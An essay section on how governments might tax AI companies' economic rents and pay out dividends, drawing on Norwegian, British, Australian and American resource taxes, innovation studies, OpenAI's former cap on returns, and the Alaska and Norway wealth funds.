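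To make the promise binding, the company would need a contract with someone who could sue, such as a foundation set up to receive the money. A public statement would not be enough. The other party would also have to give something in return, since courts often refuse to enforce a promise of a gift. The contract would have to define profit, cover subsidiaries and bind any company that bought the business. Otherwise, the owners could move the model to a new company that had not signed it. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that American company law gives directors enough freedom to make such a commitment, because courts usually accept corporate giving that could plausibly help the business. That argument is easier to defend for a promise costing $89 million than for one costing $58 billion.

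No leading AI company appears to have adopted the clause. The nearest thing to it was OpenAI's 2019 limit on its first outside investors' returns, which were capped at 100 times their money, with anything beyond that going to the non-profit that controlled the company. In October 2025 OpenAI replaced the limit with ordinary shares. The non-profit got about 26 percent of them, and the right to more if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years.

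The non-profit may have done well from the exchange, since 26 percent of a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars is more certain than a claim to everything above a very high limit. But it gave up most of the extreme gains that the limit had reserved for it. Investors had little reason to renegotiate the limit until such returns seemed possible. A windfall clause would face the same pressure, so it would need a beneficiary that the company did not control and that could refuse to change the terms.

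## Checking whether the levy discourages investment

A levy that is neutral in theory may still discourage investment, so a government needs a way to tell whether it does. Investors could start fewer projects, move them abroad, or demand a higher return before investing.

Estimating the levy's effect requires a comparison with similar countries that don't have one. Suppose AI investment rises from 100 to 130 in the three years after a country introduces a levy, while investment in similar countries without one rises from 100 to 150. The gap suggests that the levy reduced the country's investment by 20, but it can overstate the loss if some investment moved to the other countries. If both figures would have reached 140 without the levy, and the levy moved 10 across the border, the country lost only 10 and worldwide investment did not fall.

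Very generous deductions can also lead companies to invest too much, so high investment under a high tax is weak evidence that the tax is neutral. This is true even in Norway, the example supporters of rent taxes cite most often.

### Norway's 78 percent

Oil companies in Norway pay the ordinary company tax of 22 percent and a special tax of 71.8 percent. They deduct the ordinary tax before they calculate the special one, so on a profit of 100 they pay 22 in ordinary tax and 56 in special tax, or 78 percent in total. Norwegian Petroleum's *The petroleum tax system* estimates that oil and gas companies paid about 374 billion kroner in tax for 2025.

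The state also bears most of the losses. An established company that spends 100 on a dry well deducts the cost from its profits elsewhere on the Norwegian shelf and saves 78 in tax. A newcomer without profits can claim 71.80 from the state, as Norwegian Petroleum's *Fundamental regulatory principles* explains, and can set the loss against its ordinary tax in later years.

Until 2022, companies normally spread the special-tax deduction for an investment over several years and received an extra deduction, called uplift, partly to make up for the wait. They now deduct the whole amount at once, but can no longer deduct financing costs when calculating the special tax. This brings the special tax close to the cash-flow tax that is neutral in theory.

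Companies invested 273 billion kroner in Norwegian oil and gas in 2025, the third year of strong growth, according to Statistics Norway's *Growth in petroleum investment in 2025*. But the agency ties that growth closely to a temporary tax package from June 2020, when the pandemic had cut demand for oil.

Under the package, a company could deduct 124 from its special-tax base for every 100 it invested, which saved it 69 at the special rate of 56 percent then in force. Ordinary tax relief, spread over six years, was worth up to 22 more. The state therefore paid around 90 percent of the cost of a new field and took 78 percent of its income. If a field cost 100 and was certain to bring in only 60, in present value, the company would have spent about 10 after tax relief and kept 13 of the income, while the country lost 40. Companies may never have proposed a field that bad, but the terms were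 so generous that the rush of projects just before the deadline at the end of 2022 is weak evidence of how investors respond to a neutral tax.

As those projects near completion, companies expect to invest 266 billion kroner in 2026 and 237 billion in 2027, according to Offshore Engineer's *Norway's Oil and Gas Spending Outlook Shifts Toward 2027* (2026). The 2027 figure may well rise, since companies put it at only 201 billion early in 2026. The fields they approve solely under the 2022 rules will be a much better test of whether the levy discourages investment.

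The government had made its terms less generous in 2013 by cutting the total uplift on new investments from 30 to 22 percent, according to Offshore Energy's *Norwegian Gov't to Reduce Tax Deductions for Oil & Gas Sector*. *Modeling the response to exogenous shocks* (Berg, Bøhren and Vassnes, 2018) used a model of an oil field to estimate that the change reduced the field's value to shareholders by 12 percent and considerably altered its best design. The state oil company, Statoil, postponed its Johan Castberg field in the Barents Sea soon after the announcement, and The Arctic Institute's *Taxation and Arctic Resource Development* (2013) describes how headlines treated this as proof that taxes stifle investment. But Statoil also had doubts about the field's size and cost. Although the tax change may have delayed the project, the field began producing in 2025.

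Industry warnings are weak evidence that a levy discourages investment. In 2003, according to World Oil's *International politics*, oil companies argued that an after-tax return of 15 to 18 percent was too low to attract much investment to Norway's ageing fields, and they wanted the special tax halved. The state did not agree, and the combined rate has stayed at 78 percent since 1992, as *Taxation and investment decisions* notes. Companies kept investing, though higher oil prices and new refunds for exploration helped.

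Norway's experience shows that investors will accept a tax rate of 78 percent when the state bears a similar share of the cost. It can't show how much they would have invested at a lower rate, because there is no otherwise identical country with a lower rate to compare it with.

### Waterfalls that revert to the state

Norway once used a different method for hydropower, called *hjemfall*, or reversion. From the early twentieth century, private companies could get licences to use a waterfall for a limited period, commonly 60 years or more. When the licence ended, the state took over the waterfall, dam and power station without paying for them.

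Giving up a power station to the state after 60 years costs the first investor very little. A station that will be worth 100 in 60 years is worth 0.33 today to an investor who requires a return of 10 percent a year, and 5.35 to one who requires 5 percent. Private companies kept building under these terms, though nobody can say how many more stations they would have built without them. In 2007 the court that oversees Norway's trade agreement with the European Union ruled against the scheme because public owners did not face the same reversion. Norway then chose to keep hydropower mostly in public ownership.

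Reversion to the state works for a waterfall because the waterfall is still valuable after 60 years, but an AI model would be worthless by then. A state that took the model after two years would get something useful, but it would also take much of what investors had paid for.

### Eighty-four changes in oil taxes

Oil companies often work in several countries at once, which allows a better comparison. In *Quantifying supply-side climate policies*, Ahlvik, Andersen and colleagues (2026) compared each company's activity in countries that changed their taxes on oil production with the same company's activity elsewhere. They studied 84 tax changes between 2000 and 2019, 54 of them increases.

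Each extra percentage point of tax reduced exploration spending by 2.6 percent on average, by 2.2 percent in the first five years and 4.1 percent later. Discoveries fell by 4.3 percent, but production from existing conventional wells hardly changed, so a government that watched only production would have missed these declines for years. The researchers found no evidence that companies had moved their exploration to other countries.

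These were taxes on production or revenue, with no deduction for costs, like the royalty that closed the $45 coal mine. Ahlvik and colleagues did not estimate the effect of profit taxes, because small differences in deduction rules can greatly change how much such taxes distort investment. Their figures are more useful as a warning about revenue levies. If AI developers responded as oil explorers do, which nobody has established, a 3 percent levy on revenue would reduce spending on new projects by about 7 or 8 percent.

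### Windfall taxes in the United States and Britain

The American windfall profit tax of 1980 was also a tax on sales, despite its name. Congress introduced it as the government removed price controls on oil. The Congressional Research Service's *The Crude Oil Windfall Profit Tax of the 1980s* explains that the tax took a share of the difference between the market price and a base price set by law. For most oil from older fields, large companies paid 70 percent of that difference. In 1980 the market price averaged $32.37 and the base price was $12.81, so the tax came to about $13.70 a barrel. A company with high costs could owe as much per barrel as one with low costs, though the tax could not exceed 90 percent of a company's net income from the oil.

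The government expected $393 billion from the tax and collected $80 billion. Receipts fell from $24.3 billion in 1981 to $0.4 billion in 1986, according to FRED's *Taxes on production and imports*. By 1988 oil sold for $13.25 a barrel, below the base price, which had risen with inflation to $19.54. Congress repealed the tax that year.

The Congressional Research Service estimates that the tax reduced domestic oil production by between 1.2 and 8.0 percent. The range reflects three different assumptions about how strongly producers respond to price. Rao (2018), in *Taxes and US Oil Production*, measured the response using records of individual wells in California and found that a 10 percent fall in the after-tax price reduced output by about 3 to 4 percent. Few owners shut their wells, and most of the reduction came from wells that kept pumping more slowly. Ahlvik and colleagues found no such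 response in conventional wells. California's heavy oil is expensive to extract, which may explain the difference.

Britain's Energy Profits Levy, introduced in 2022 after Russia invaded Ukraine, is closer to a tax on profit. It raised the effective tax rate on North Sea oil and gas from about 40 percent to 78 percent, and the government has said it will keep the levy until 2030, according to Journal of Petroleum Technology's *UK Government Keeps Oil and Gas Windfall Tax Until 2030*. Britain reached Norway's rate suddenly, after companies had made many of their investments.

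Suppose a company spent 100 on a British field before the levy and deducted the cost at 40 percent, leaving an outlay of 60. It expected the field to bring in 150, of which it would keep 90 after tax. With the levy raising the tax rate to 78 percent, it keeps only 33, which is less than its outlay. A Norwegian company with the same field would have deducted the cost at 78 percent, spent 22 of its own money and kept 33.

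For new British investment, by contrast, the tax terms favour spending before the levy ends. A company with enough profit elsewhere could spend 100 in 2028, save 78 in tax and pay only 40 percent on income after the levy ends. If companies still hold back, they may have too few good sites or doubt that the levy will end.

The official forecasts do not show whether the levy discourages investment. The Office for Budget Responsibility's *Oil and gas revenues* projected in November 2025 that all North Sea taxes would raise £2.7 billion in 2025–26. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, reports that the same office expects only £0.3 billion in 2030–31, because of falling production. The levy will also have ended by then, which explains part of the drop.

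In Rigzone's *OEUK Says UK Budget Delivers 'Bitter Blow' to Workers*, the industry association blames policy, "not geology", for the decline. It also claimed that scrapping the levy in 2026 would bring £50 billion of investment, according to S&P Global. But North Sea production has been falling for more than two decades, and the government has also stopped issuing licences for new exploration. The levy has probably discouraged some investment, but nobody has convincingly separated its effect from those of these other factors.

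### Two Australian taxes

In May 2010 the Australian government proposed a 40 percent tax on mining profits, the second of the two designs Quiggin compared. Mining companies paid for a large advertising campaign against it. The prime minister lost his job in June, and his successor agreed on a narrower version with the three largest companies. This version, the Minerals Resource Rent Tax, began in July 2012 and applied only to coal and iron ore, at an effective rate of 22.5 percent.

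The settlement let companies deduct the market value of the mines they already owned. A mine's market value includes the rent that buyers expect from it, so this deduction left much of the rent untaxed. The tax raised about A$126 million in its first six months, although the government had forecast A$2 billion for the year. Parliament repealed it in 2014.

Mining investment peaked around the time the tax began and then fell. But iron ore prices also fell, and companies were finishing the large projects of the boom. The tax collected so little that it can hardly have caused the decline by itself, though fear of a heavier tax may have contributed.

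Australia's older petroleum tax has lasted much longer, but it is a weaker test of investors' tolerance than its 40 percent rate suggests. Companies carry unused deductions forward, and the deductions grow each year. In an example from Nassios, a gas project spends A$10 billion and earns nothing for ten years. At 10 percent a year, its deductions grow to A$25.9 billion over that time. In 2023 the tax raised about A$2.3 billion, some 13 percent of Nassios's estimate of the rent.

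High costs do not seem to explain Australia's lower tax take. Before any allowance for equipment, the operating surplus of its oil and gas industry was 73 percent of output, close to Norway's 79 percent. But all taxes on the industry's profits came to 15 percent of that surplus in Australia and 48 percent in Norway. Companies built enormous gas plants under the Australian rules, but they could expect to wait many years before paying much rent tax. Their decisions are poor evidence that they would have built the plants under a tax that collected 40 percent of the rent.

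A recent reform limits the deductions some gas projects can use in one year to 90 percent of their taxable receipts, though they can use the rest later. The limit also applies to plants that companies had already paid for. Nassios notes a common concern that retrospective changes like this can take quasi-rents and make investors wary.

### Inventors and drug companies

Oil explorers differ from AI developers in many ways, so studies of how taxes affect research are more relevant. In *Taxation and Innovation in the Twentieth Century* (2022), Ufuk Akcigit and colleagues linked American inventors who had patented since 1920 to the taxes in the states where they lived. They compared inventors in the same state and year who faced different tax rates because some were likely to earn more. They also compared neighbouring counties in different states.

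Higher taxes on people and companies reduced the number of patents but not their average quality. At the state level, an extra percentage point of tax was associated with roughly 4 to 6 percent fewer patents, depending on the tax. Only part of this drop came from inventors and companies moving to other states. Inventors who worked for companies responded more to corporate taxes than those who worked alone.

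In an earlier study, *Taxation and the International Mobility of Inventors* (2016), Akcigit, Baslandze and Stantcheva followed the most successful inventors across eight rich countries. If a country raised its top tax rate from 40 to 50 percent, inventors would keep a sixth less of each extra dollar. They estimate that the number of leading foreign inventors there would fall by about a sixth, but the number of leading domestic ones by only about half a percent. This matters for AI because many leading researchers work outside their countries of birth.

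These results are a reason to worry about raising the ordinary corporate tax on AI companies. They apply much less directly to a cash-flow tax, since none of the taxes studied refunded the cost of failed research at the same rate as it taxed the profits from success. The finding about foreign inventors would matter more if companies passed part of the levy on to their researchers through lower pay.

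Drug companies resemble AI developers more closely. They spend heavily on research, most attempts fail, and the few successes earn far more than they cost to produce. In *Market Size in Innovation* (2004), Daron Acemoglu and Joshua Linn used changes in the age of the American population to predict which kinds of drug would gain customers. When the potential market for a type of drug grew by 1 percent, the number of new drugs of that type rose by about 4 percent or more. Pierre Dubois and colleagues found a much smaller effect in *Market Size and Pharmaceutical Innovation* (2015), where a 1 percent rise in expected revenue increased the number of new drugs by about 0.23 percent. On their estimate, the industry needs about $2.5 billion of extra revenue to produce one more new drug.

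A levy that took a fifth of expected revenue and reimbursed no costs would lead to about 5 percent fewer drugs under the smaller estimate, and almost 60 percent fewer if the effect were 4 percent. Both studies suggest that some of the profit on successful drugs is quasi-rent. Neither shows how much research would still be worth doing if the state also paid a fifth of its costs.

The harm can also take a long time to appear. In 2021 the US Congressional Budget Office simulated a policy that cut expected profits on the most lucrative drugs by 15 to 25 percent. In the simulation, the number of new drugs fell by only 0.5 percent in the first decade, because companies finished most of the work they had begun, but by 8 percent in the third. AI developers release new models far more often than drug companies release new drugs, so a fall in model development should become visible sooner, though the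 effect on fundamental research might still take many years to appear.

### OpenAI's limit on returns

OpenAI's limit on its investors' returns resembled a 100 percent tax on anything above a very high threshold. It did not stop OpenAI from raising money. Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019, four months after the company announced the limit, and agreed in January 2023 to invest billions more.

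Later investors pressed OpenAI to change the arrangement. Those who supplied $6.6 billion in October 2024 could ask for their money back if the company did not restructure within two years. A further round of up to $40 billion, led by SoftBank in 2025, would have halved if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of that year. OpenAI removed the limit in October 2025.

This is reasonable evidence that a limit on returns need not deter early investors if they are unlikely to reach it, and that a private promise may not last once large sums depend on changing it. It is much weaker evidence about the effect of a levy, because the same investors disliked other features of OpenAI's structure, such as the non-profit's control, and nobody can observe how much the company would have raised without the limit. OpenAI's later investors also had limits lower than 100 times their money, so the early terms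 do not show how tight the later limits were.

Whether a limit deters investors depends on how much of the expected return comes from extreme success. Suppose an investor puts in $10 million and sees a 1 percent chance of getting back 300 times that sum and a 99 percent chance of getting nothing. The expected return is $30 million without a limit and $10 million with a limit of 100 times the investment. If the best possible result were 50 times the investment, the same limit would not change the expected return.

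OpenAI also had to compete for investment with developers that offered unlimited returns. A national levy would treat all developers in the country alike, so investors could avoid it only by choosing another country or another industry. A levy should therefore discourage investment less than a limit on returns at one company, at least if other countries have similar taxes.

### The reward for discovery

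Even a perfect tax on natural resources could discourage people from searching for them. Bryan Caplan objected on Econlib (2012) that a tax on the unimproved value of land weakens the incentive to look for new land and for better uses of existing land. Gochenour and Caplan (2013) developed the point in *An entrepreneurial critique of Georgism* with a model of people searching for resources.

Suppose five surveys cost 10 each and one finds a deposit worth 100. The search as a whole yields a gain of 50. But if the state treats the deposit as part of the land and takes its whole value, the searchers lose 50, so they would not search. The objection is clearly right about a tax of this kind.

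Foldvary (2014) answered in *Reply to the Caplan and Gochenour critique of Georgism* that discovering a resource differs from producing it. In a comment quoted by Bleeding Heart Libertarians, Foldvary also said that the value exploration adds to a site is a capital good, which a land tax should exempt. This definition of land may be sound, but it doesn't determine how much to exempt. If the searchers can keep all 100, the state has no rent left to tax. If they can keep only the 10 that the successful survey cost, they still lose the 40 they spent on the failed ones.

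Sharing the cost of search, as Moses and Brigham propose, is a better answer. At Norway's rate, the state would pay 39 of the 50 spent on surveys and take 78 of the deposit's value of 100. The searchers would spend 11 and receive 22. They would make less than they would without the levy, but any search that was worthwhile without it would remain so.

Caplan's phrase about better uses is harder to deal with and matters most for AI. Someone may notice that an existing model could plan bus routes or read old land records. The idea may take only attention, which leaves the state no expense to share. As with founders' unpaid work, the tax rate has to leave enough for people who contribute mostly ideas.

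### Sharing the cost of AI research

Norway can share exploration costs partly because it can check what the money is spent on. Companies started 49 exploration wells in 2025 and made 21 discoveries, according to Statistics Norway, and spent 22.1 billion kroner on exploration drilling. The state's 78 percent share comes to about 17 billion kroner, or $1.8 billion. Officials know where each well is, companies need a licence to drill it, and the state is often a partner in the licence, with its own records of the costs.

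Some AI costs are nearly as easy to check. A training run uses a known number of processors for a known number of hours, and a developer has bills for the computers and the electricity. The state would also owe a refund only when costs exceeded revenue. If the United States had applied a 78 percent cash-flow tax to Anthropic in the third quarter of 2026, the company's $567 million operating loss would have entitled it to a refund of about $440 million, plus relief for any equipment it had bought, which would be expensive but possible for the government to pay.

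The purpose of the work is harder to check because the same engineers may both improve a model and sell it to customers. The distinction matters a great deal if the refund applies only to research, but not if the levy covers all of the company's income, because a cash-flow tax treats both activities as ordinary costs. Britain's tax authority estimated that error and fraud accounted for about 17 percent of the cost of its research tax reliefs in 2020–21.

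The larger problem is that an AI company, unlike an oil company, can take the results of its investment abroad. Suppose a developer spends 100 on research, receives 78 of that from the state and produces a model worth 300. If it moves the model to another country before earning anything, the state has paid 78 and collects no levy.

If the state only asked for the 78 back, it would still miss its share of the successes while paying for the failures. To remain a partner, it would have to treat the move as a sale at market value and collect 78 percent of 300, or 234. The company might not have that much cash, so the state would probably have to accept payment over several years or take shares. Officials would also have to value a model that nobody had offered for sale. And the researchers could leave with much of what they had learned without transferring any model.

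The environmental group Bellona complained that Norway's refunds broke European rules on state aid, but the finance ministry successfully defended them, according to Labmate Online. A refund for AI companies alone could bring similar complaints from other industries. A government would have a stronger case if the refund were part of a tax that also collected more when the companies succeeded.

A state could share the cost of AI research, but it should start with costs that are easy to verify and a rate well below Norway's. The lower rate would reduce both the reward for inflated claims and the state's loss if a company left.

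### Surprise levies and believable promises

An unexpected levy cannot discourage investments people have already made. Owners will keep using their existing data centres and models if these still cover their running costs. But investors who have seen one surprise levy will allow for another when they decide whether to invest again. A government short of money may overlook this and regard the levy as harmless, and it will have the same temptation next time.

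Suppose a project costs 100 and should bring in 130 a year later, and investors require 120. They fear a levy that would take a quarter of the receipts, or 32.50. Let p be the probability they give it. They will invest only if

130 − 32.5·p ≥ 120,

which means that p can be at most about 31 percent. If they put the chance at 20 percent, they still go ahead, but the next project has to promise receipts of at least 126 instead of 120. The return they require before any levy has risen from 20 to 26 percent, although the government has collected nothing from the project and may never do so.

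Gochenour and Caplan make this point about gradual reform too, because a small tax on land may lead owners to expect a larger one. Lund describes the problem in oil and mining, where governments are tempted to raise taxes after a price increase or a large discovery but do not cut them after a disappointment. If companies know that a government cannot commit itself, they invest less, which leaves both them and the government worse off.

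A written promise not to change the tax is not a very reliable remedy. A mine can outlast the government that made the promise by decades, and a later government can often recover the money through some other charge. A strict promise can also prevent sensible changes. Denmark gave its oil companies such a guarantee in 2003, and Lund warned that it would stop the state from lowering the ordinary company tax and raising the rent tax by the same amount. For AI, a promise never to change the rate would be hard to believe, because nobody can predict the industry's profits ten years ahead.

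Investors have better reason to trust a government that pays its share of the cost at the start, because they have less of their own money at risk. A long record of stable tax rates also helps. Norway has changed its deductions several times, but it has kept the combined oil tax at 78 percent through high and low prices. However, *Rent Taxes on Natural Resources in Norway* (Amundsen 2024) reports that the country took an extra share of hydropower income in 2022 and 2023 because rents were extremely high.

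A government can also announce in advance how the tax will respond to a windfall. Britain has promised a permanent mechanism for oil and gas price shocks once its levy ends. Lund cites economists who favour rates that rise with profits because voters are less likely to demand a new tax if the existing one already takes more in good years. But such rates make a cash-flow tax less neutral.

The state could also compensate investors whenever the rate rises. In the ten-venture example, raising the cash-flow tax from 50 to 70 percent after the refund left investors with 450 when they required 600. The state could increase its share of the original cost to 70 percent as well by paying them another 200 plus 4 percent interest. They would then have 658, which is less than the 750 they expected but more than they required. A law that made this payment automatic would let a future government change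 the rate without taking any of the return that investors required to invest.

Norway introduced its rent tax on onshore wind in 2024, although few existing wind farms were likely to pay it soon. Amundsen explains that the government thought the tax would be harder to introduce once the industry had matured. The same reasoning favours setting the terms of an AI levy before most developers make large profits. Investors could then take the levy into account when deciding whether to invest, and the government would not have to claim, as Senator Sanders does for his share transfer, that it will take a large sum only once.

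Support from several parties would make the promise more credible, particularly in the United States, where one Congress cannot stop the next from changing a tax. An investor planning a data centre that will run for 15 years has to consider what the opposition would do in power.

### What to watch after the levy begins

Before the levy starts, a government should collect several years of figures and decide which comparisons it will use. Otherwise, each side will choose the comparison that suits it. The baseline should end when the government announces the levy, because investors may react well before the first payment is due.

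| Sign of harm | Useful comparison | Another possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer new AI companies and first funding rounds | Similar countries without the levy, and other software companies at home | A general fall in AI share prices |
| Training runs, patents or researchers moving abroad | The trend before the announcement | Cheaper power or easier visas elsewhere |
| Investors paying less for the same expected profit | Similar companies abroad | Higher interest rates or greater risk |
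| Large companies starting a growing share of projects | Industries outside the levy | The rising cost of training models |
| Many companies just below a size threshold | The spread of company sizes before the levy | Other rules with the same threshold |
| Refund claims growing much faster than research | Payroll and computing records | A real increase in research |

The early stages of investment are the most important to watch. Ahlvik and colleagues cite a study of a Norwegian tax reform, which found that companies changed their licence applications after a year but their drilling only after three to five years. For AI, the equivalent early signs would be requests for grid connections, orders for processors and the hiring of researchers. Total spending on data centres could keep rising for years because of contracts companies signed before the levy.

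There are so few leading developers that one company's decision to build elsewhere, for reasons unrelated to tax, could change the national figures. Officials should therefore also look at individual projects. They could require companies that claim refunds to show, in confidence, the return they expected from each large investment they approved or rejected. Companies would have some reason to exaggerate the levy's effect, but that is harder in documents they also use to persuade their own directors and lenders.

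The response should depend on which sign appears. If new companies disappear while large ones keep investing, the refunds are probably too slow or too small, and a lower rate would be a poorly targeted remedy. If companies keep their research at home but move their models abroad, the problem is the tax base. The strongest reason to cut the rate would be a general fall in new projects compared with similar countries. This holds only if the fall began after the levy was announced and any drop in the taxed companies' share prices was not just part of a wider market fall.

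## Paying out the dividend

A government can spend the money from a levy or a shareholding, save it or pay it out in cash. Suppose that Nvidia's operating income, now about $310 billion a year, were all rent and that a tax took half. The tax would raise $155 billion a year, or about $456 for each of 340 million Americans. If the government instead put the money into a fund that earned 4 percent a year after inflation, and paid out only that return, each year of saving would add about $18 to everyone's annual payment. The payment would take 25 years to reach $456, but it would then continue even if the rent disappeared.

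Oil countries have a reason to save because each barrel they sell leaves less for future generations. AI does not run out in this way, and it will probably make people in 2050 richer. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) point out in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* that faster growth is a reason to let people today share in future gains, although higher returns on investment would be a reason to save more. The better argument for saving AI revenue is that the rent may be temporary. But someone who loses a job to AI next year needs help long before a new fund could pay much.

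The choice between cash and public services depends partly on who owns the money. Flomenhoft argues that common assets belong to citizens, not the state, so citizens should receive the rent as shareholders receive dividends. If the public doesn't own what AI companies use, this argument for cash doesn't apply, and governments must weigh cash payments against spending on services such as schools and hospitals.

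A government that pays cash also has to decide who counts as an owner. Alaska pays nearly everyone who lives there, including children and permanent residents who are not US citizens. It first planned to pay adults $50 for every year they had lived in the state since 1959, but in 1982 the US Supreme Court ruled that this discriminated against newcomers.

### Alaska's yearly cheque

In 1969, a year after the discovery of the Prudhoe Bay oil field, a single sale of drilling leases brought Alaska $900 million, more than its budget. *From Oil Wells to Citizens’ Wealth* (Kaznacheev, 2026) describes how the state spent freely and had little to show for it by the mid-1970s. In 1976 voters amended the constitution to put at least a quarter of mineral royalties into a permanent fund. The legislature may spend the fund's earnings but not its principal. The first deposit was $734,000, and by June 30,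 2026 the fund held $91.9 billion, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *APFC Board Approves Audited FY26 Financials and Advances FY28 Budget Proposal* (2026).

Alaska has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982. Kaznacheev cites research which found that the dividend did not reduce overall employment, though part-time work rose slightly. The research also found that it has kept 15,000 to 25,000 Alaskans above the poverty line since 1990. This is good evidence about payments of $1,000 or $2,000, but not about payments large enough to live on. Kaznacheev also lists the doubling of Alaska's output per person over 50 years among its achievements, but output per person grew at least as fast in the United States as a whole.

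For decades, a formula in state law set the dividend. Since a 2017 ruling by the state's supreme court, the legislature has had to approve the money each year and can depart from the formula, as Alaska News' *Permanent Fund sends $3.8 billion to the state as it grows* (2026) explains. Since 2018 the state has drawn 5 percent of the fund's average value over several years to pay for both dividends and public services, so a larger dividend leaves less for services such as schools and roads.

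Legislators have mostly favored public services over the dividend. In 2024 they gave services three quarters of the draw, according to the Petersburg Pilot's *PFD plus energy rebate confirmed at $1,702, direct deposits on Oct. 3* (2024). The 2025 dividend was $1,000, which the Juneau reporter Sabbatini notes was the lowest since 1982 after inflation. The old formula would have paid about $3,800, according to 860 AM The Answer's *Alaskans are receiving $1,000 checks. Here's why*. Paying that amount to 600,000 people would have cost about $2.3 billion of the $3.8 billion draw, instead of $0.6 billion.

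In April 2026 the Alaska House voted 21 to 19 for a budget with a $1,500 dividend (Smith, 2026, *Alaska House passes draft operating budget with a $1,500 PFD*). The final budget kept the dividend at $1,000 and added a $200 energy payment, because war with Iran had raised the state's oil revenue. The extra $500 in the House's dividend would have cost about $300 million, nearly twice the one-time increase for public schools in the House budget.

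Cutting the dividend works like a tax of the same amount on every person. A cut of $2,800 costs a family of four $11,200 whether its income is $40,000 or $400,000. Keithley (2026), an advocate of the dividend, argues in *Why the Permanent Fund Dividend is an important part of Alaska’s response* that such cuts make it harder for middle- and lower-income families to pay their bills. He is right about the effect of the cut alone, but those families may also depend most on the services that the money saved pays for.

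The legislature has been less careful about protecting the fund over the long term. In the last fiscal year it skipped the transfer, estimated at $1.5 billion, that keeps the principal in line with inflation. The money is still in the fund, but in an account that legislators can spend from. The Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation wants to merge the two accounts into one endowment with automatic protection against inflation and a reliable yearly draw.

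### Norway's spending rule

Norway puts the state's net petroleum revenue into a fund that invests abroad, rather than paying it out to citizens. The fund was worth 22,014 billion kroner (about $2.3 trillion) at the end of September 2026, according to NRK's *Negativ avkastning for oljefondet i tredje kvartal* (2026). The government transfers part of the fund to its ordinary budget each year, and over time it aims to spend only the fund's expected return after inflation.

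The government assumed a return of 4 percent when it adopted the rule in 2001, and has assumed 3 percent since the 2018 budget. The Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *3.1 Fiscal policy in 2026* estimates that if the government spends 2.7 percent of the fund in normal years, its spending will average about 3 percent over time, because it spends more in bad years. For 2027 the government proposes to spend 608.4 billion kroner, or 2.7 percent of the fund, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Vil bruke 608,4 mrd. oljekroner neste år* (2026).

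| | Alaska | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the fund | $91.9 billion | $2.3 trillion |
| Value per resident | about $124,000 | about $410,000 |
| Next yearly draw | $4.0 billion | about $64 billion |
| Draw per resident | about $5,400 | about $11,400 |
| Cash paid to each eligible resident in 2026 | $1,000, plus $200 for energy | None |

Norway has been better at saving windfalls. The war that led to Alaska's extra $200 also raised the Norwegian state's expected oil and gas revenue for 2026 from $60.7 billion to $78.7 billion. *Norway O&G Revenue Forecast Jumps 30% for '26* (2026) reports that the government wanted to add the extra money to the fund, partly because spending it at home could push up inflation and interest rates.

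The rule restrains spending less when share prices rise. The fund has more than doubled in value since the start of 2020, so 2.7 percent of it is now a much larger sum. The fund paid for 21.5 percent of government spending in 2024 and a planned 26.8 percent in 2026. The ministry warns that this reliance makes the budget more vulnerable to a lasting fall in the fund's value. *Vi er feite, og slankekuren starter snart* ("We are fat, and the diet starts soon") (Skard, 2026) cites a ministry calculation that the government will have to find 8 billion kroner for 2028 to 2030. That is small compared with annual spending of more than 2,000 billion, but it suggests that the fund no longer covers every new expense.

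### What AI shares would pay each American

A public wealth fund for AI would start with shares rather than royalties. A 5 percent stake in a company worth $1.75 trillion, about twice OpenAI's valuation in March, is worth $87.5 billion. A yearly draw of 4 percent would yield $3.5 billion, or about $10 for each of 340 million Americans. If the fund that Senator Sanders proposes were really worth $7 trillion, the same draw would yield $280 billion, or about $820 each. A draw of 3 percent, the return Norway assumes for its fund, would reduce that to about $620.

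None of these sums comes close to a basic income. Dynan and colleagues estimate that paying everyone $15,000 a year, slightly less than the poverty line for a single person, would cost more than $5 trillion annually. A fund that paid out 4 percent of its value each year would need about $128 trillion to cover that.

The $820 also depends on profits that the companies have not yet earned. A standard formula for the value of shares is

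value = D / (r − g),

where D is next year's profit available to the shareholders, r is the return they require and g is the rate at which they expect profit to grow. Suppose the fund's share of next year's profit is $140 billion, investors require 10 percent and they expect growth of 8 percent. The shares are then worth $7 trillion. If investors lowered their growth forecast to 4 percent, the value would fall to $2.3 trillion and the payment to about $275, although next year's profit would be the same. If they expected no growth at all, the shares would be worth $1.4 trillion, so four fifths of the $7 trillion is a forecast of growth. No company can grow by 8 percent a year forever, but the formula shows how sensitive such prices are.

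A government also cannot count the same profits twice. If a new tax took half of the companies' profits, the government's shares would lose about half their value and the payment would fall to about $410.

Buying shares now would mean paying for those forecasts in advance. Dynan and colleagues suggest that a public fund might have to invest while companies are still private, before share prices reflect most of the gains. They warn that this would be complex to administer and could lead to prominent losses.

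### Years without a surplus

A dividend paid directly from a cash-flow tax would stop in any year when the state owed companies more in refunds than it collected. Paying it from a fund avoids this, but the fund's value can fall sharply. Norway's fund fell from above 20,000 billion kroner in February 2025 to just below 18,000 billion in April. That loss was more than three times what the government planned to spend from the fund in the following year.

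Alaska bases its draw on the fund's average value over five years, which spreads out the effect of such falls on payments. If a $7 trillion AI fund lost half its value and did not recover, a draw of 4 percent of the current value would cut the payment from $820 to $410 at once. With a five-year average, the payment would fall by about $82 a year for five years. The slower cut would take about $280 billion more from the fund than the immediate one, or 8 percent of its value after the loss. Norway relies more on judgment. Under its guideline, the government should adjust spending gradually after a large change in the fund's value, which is easier if it spends less than the expected return in good years.

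Averaging protects recipients from swings in the stock market, but the legislature can still cut the dividend. Dynan and colleagues discuss individual accounts, which might protect recipients from such cuts. The government could give each person claims on a public fund at birth, forbid their sale, and convert them into a regular income in old age. Or it could give young adults shares in an index fund that they could sell whenever they liked. A legislature would probably find it harder to take shares from people's own accounts than to reduce next year's cheque. But people who can sell their shares can make bad financial decisions, and a claim that pays out in old age is little use to someone who loses a job at 30.

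### Sharing with the rest of the world

An American dividend would leave out about 96 percent of the world's people. If the public's claim rests on text and knowledge from every country, most contributors would get nothing. Dividing the $280 billion among all 8.3 billion people would pay each about $34 a year. That is at least eleven days' income for someone living on $3 a day, the World Bank's extreme poverty line. The 5 percent stake would pay each person about 42 cents, probably less than the cost of sending it.

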